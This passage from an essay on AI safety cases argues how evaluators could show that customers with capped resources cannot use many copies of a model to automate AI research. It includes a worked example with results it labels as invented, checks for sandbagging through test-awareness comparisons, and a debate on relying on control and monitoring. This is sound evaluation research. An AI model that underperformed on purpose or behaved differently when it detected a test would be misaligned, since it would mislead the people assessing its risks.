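Together the groups found 16 changes, so about four are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the groups search independently, but in practice they have read the same papers and may ask the same model for ideas. If both groups had found nine of the same changes, the estimate would be about 13, the number they would have found together. The search would then look complete even if the groups had only thought alike. It helps to choose the second group from a different field and to pay it a bonus for success.

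**The test leaves a margin for later improvement.** If the safety claim has to hold for six months, and capacity to run agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, an actor who can run 1,000 copies today may be able to run about 2,100 by the end of that period. The evaluator could therefore test 2,100 copies now, or set the pass mark well below the level that would be dangerous.

A margin of this kind allows for steady growth but not for new ideas. Single agents failed all 64 attempts at one of the puzzle games, yet teams of five usually solved it. Allowing for two or even ten times as many single-agent attempts might not have revealed that. Evaluators should therefore repeat part of the trial whenever someone publishes a substantially better harness, even before the expiry date.

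An evaluator should apply all four tests before stopping. If one fails and there is no money left, the evaluator should narrow the claim, for example from 1,000 copies to the 300 that the evidence supports.

### A worked argument: automating an AI research project

Suppose a developer wants to show that customers can't use its model to automate AI research. The evaluator gives copies of the model a program that trains a small language model. The copies must change the program so that the small model reaches the same accuracy with half the computing power, and the improvement must also hold for a model ten times as large. People may organise the team of copies beforehand, but may not direct the research once it begins. The evaluator knows the project is possible because six researchers have done it in three months. They have kept their method private.

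The claim is that, until 1 June 2027, no customer with at most 1,000 copies, 500 billion tokens, 60 days, 12 engineer-months and 200,000 chip-hours for experiments is likely to get the copies to complete the project. At the rate of the Fermat run, counting tokens the agents read as well as those they write, the whole team could work for ten days on slightly more than half of the 500 billion tokens, leaving the rest for practice. All 500 billion would cost about $2 million to $5 million at list prices.

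The argument has five premises. All the test results here are invented for the example.

1. **Customers can't exceed these limits.** The developer caps each account and looks for linked ones. A red team tried for a month to run more than 1,000 copies at once and failed.
2. **Anyone who could automate AI research could complete this project.** Specialists who reviewed it agree, and on other research projects the models that score higher also score higher on this one.
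3. **The copies did their best.** They solved the known-solvable subtasks at the same rate with and without signs of a test. Fine-tuning on related projects hardly changed their scores.
4. **No organisation that a customer could find would do much better than the ones tested.** The main red team spent 24 engineer-months on the search, and a second group spent 12 without seeing its work.
5. **The tested teams fell far short.** In four full-size runs, they saved 9%, 11%, 12% and 14% of the computing power. The second group's best design saved 16%. Going from 500 copies to 1,000 added one percentage point.

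Four failed runs are weak evidence on their own, because they rule out only success rates above 53%, at 95% confidence. The argument depends mostly on the gap between 16% and 50%, which is less reassuring than it would be on a task with steady progress, because one good idea can halve the cost of training at once. The evaluator can check for this by looking at how the six human researchers reached the goal. A team stuck at 16% is probably far from the goal if the researchers needed twenty small improvements, but it may be one insight away if a single insight gave them most of the saving.

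**Premise 4 is the weakest.** An evaluator can add a safety margin to the other premises by lowering the account cap, using an easier project, fine-tuning for longer and repeating the runs. More effort also helps with premise 4, but nobody can measure the quality of designs that no one has thought of.

The case should therefore be void if any team of at most 1,000 copies saves 25% or more on this project or a similar one, whether the evaluator, the developer or an outsider runs the team. A 25% saving is still well below the dangerous level, so the developer would have some time to react. To detect this, the evaluator could run a smaller version of the project every month with the best published harness. Theft or publication of the weights would also void the case, since premise 1 depends on the developer's control of its accounts.

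Once the safety case is void, the developer can't keep relying on it while preparing a new one. The developer should agree in advance what happens next, such as a lower cap on the number of copies until a new trial is complete.

This argument covers only customers. The developer's own researchers could run many times more copies, with better tools and far more experiments, so we can infer little from the result about what they could do.

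### Should evaluators give up on inability claims?

Some readers will think an argument with this many conditions isn't worth making. Barnett and Thiergart give the principle behind that view, which is that nobody should use evaluations to argue that a system is safe unless the developer has listed and justified the underlying assumptions and outside experts have reviewed them. They also want regulators to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Premise 4 would have difficulty passing such a review.

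The objection is stronger at scale because a single success disproves the claim, the number of copies people can afford keeps rising, and the results of a four-month trial may be out of date by the time it ends. The money could instead pay for better security, monitoring and limits on access, which can protect people even if the model turns out to be more capable than expected. On this view, a developer should assume that a thousand copies can do the dangerous task and build its safeguards accordingly.

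That assumption is right for the developer's own use, because nobody can test a large enough team, and for stolen weights, because the thief can wait for better methods. In those cases, developers should rely on control and security, and use trials to get warnings. The assumption would also be right for any capability where a team already comes close to the threshold.

The case for giving up on trials is weaker when customers run the copies, because how strong the safeguards must be depends on what people could do without them. Suppose a trial shows that ten copies can carry out an attack. A cap of 100 copies per customer wouldn't prevent it, so the developer has to block the attack itself. If 1,000 copies fail and all the evidence suggests that success would take many more, the same cap leaves a wide margin. A developer that skipped the trial wouldn't know which situation it was in. Barnett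 and Thiergart themselves say that evaluations provide useful information and that developers should probably run them even when they can't justify the assumptions.

Limited claims also help with decisions that developers must make before they are certain, such as whether to release a model this month, how many copies to allow each customer and which attackers to guard against first. A claim that covers customers with $1 million, applies until June and is stated with its weakest premise can inform all of these decisions, but only if the developer enforces the limits it assumes. Evaluators should therefore test the account caps as seriously as they test the model.
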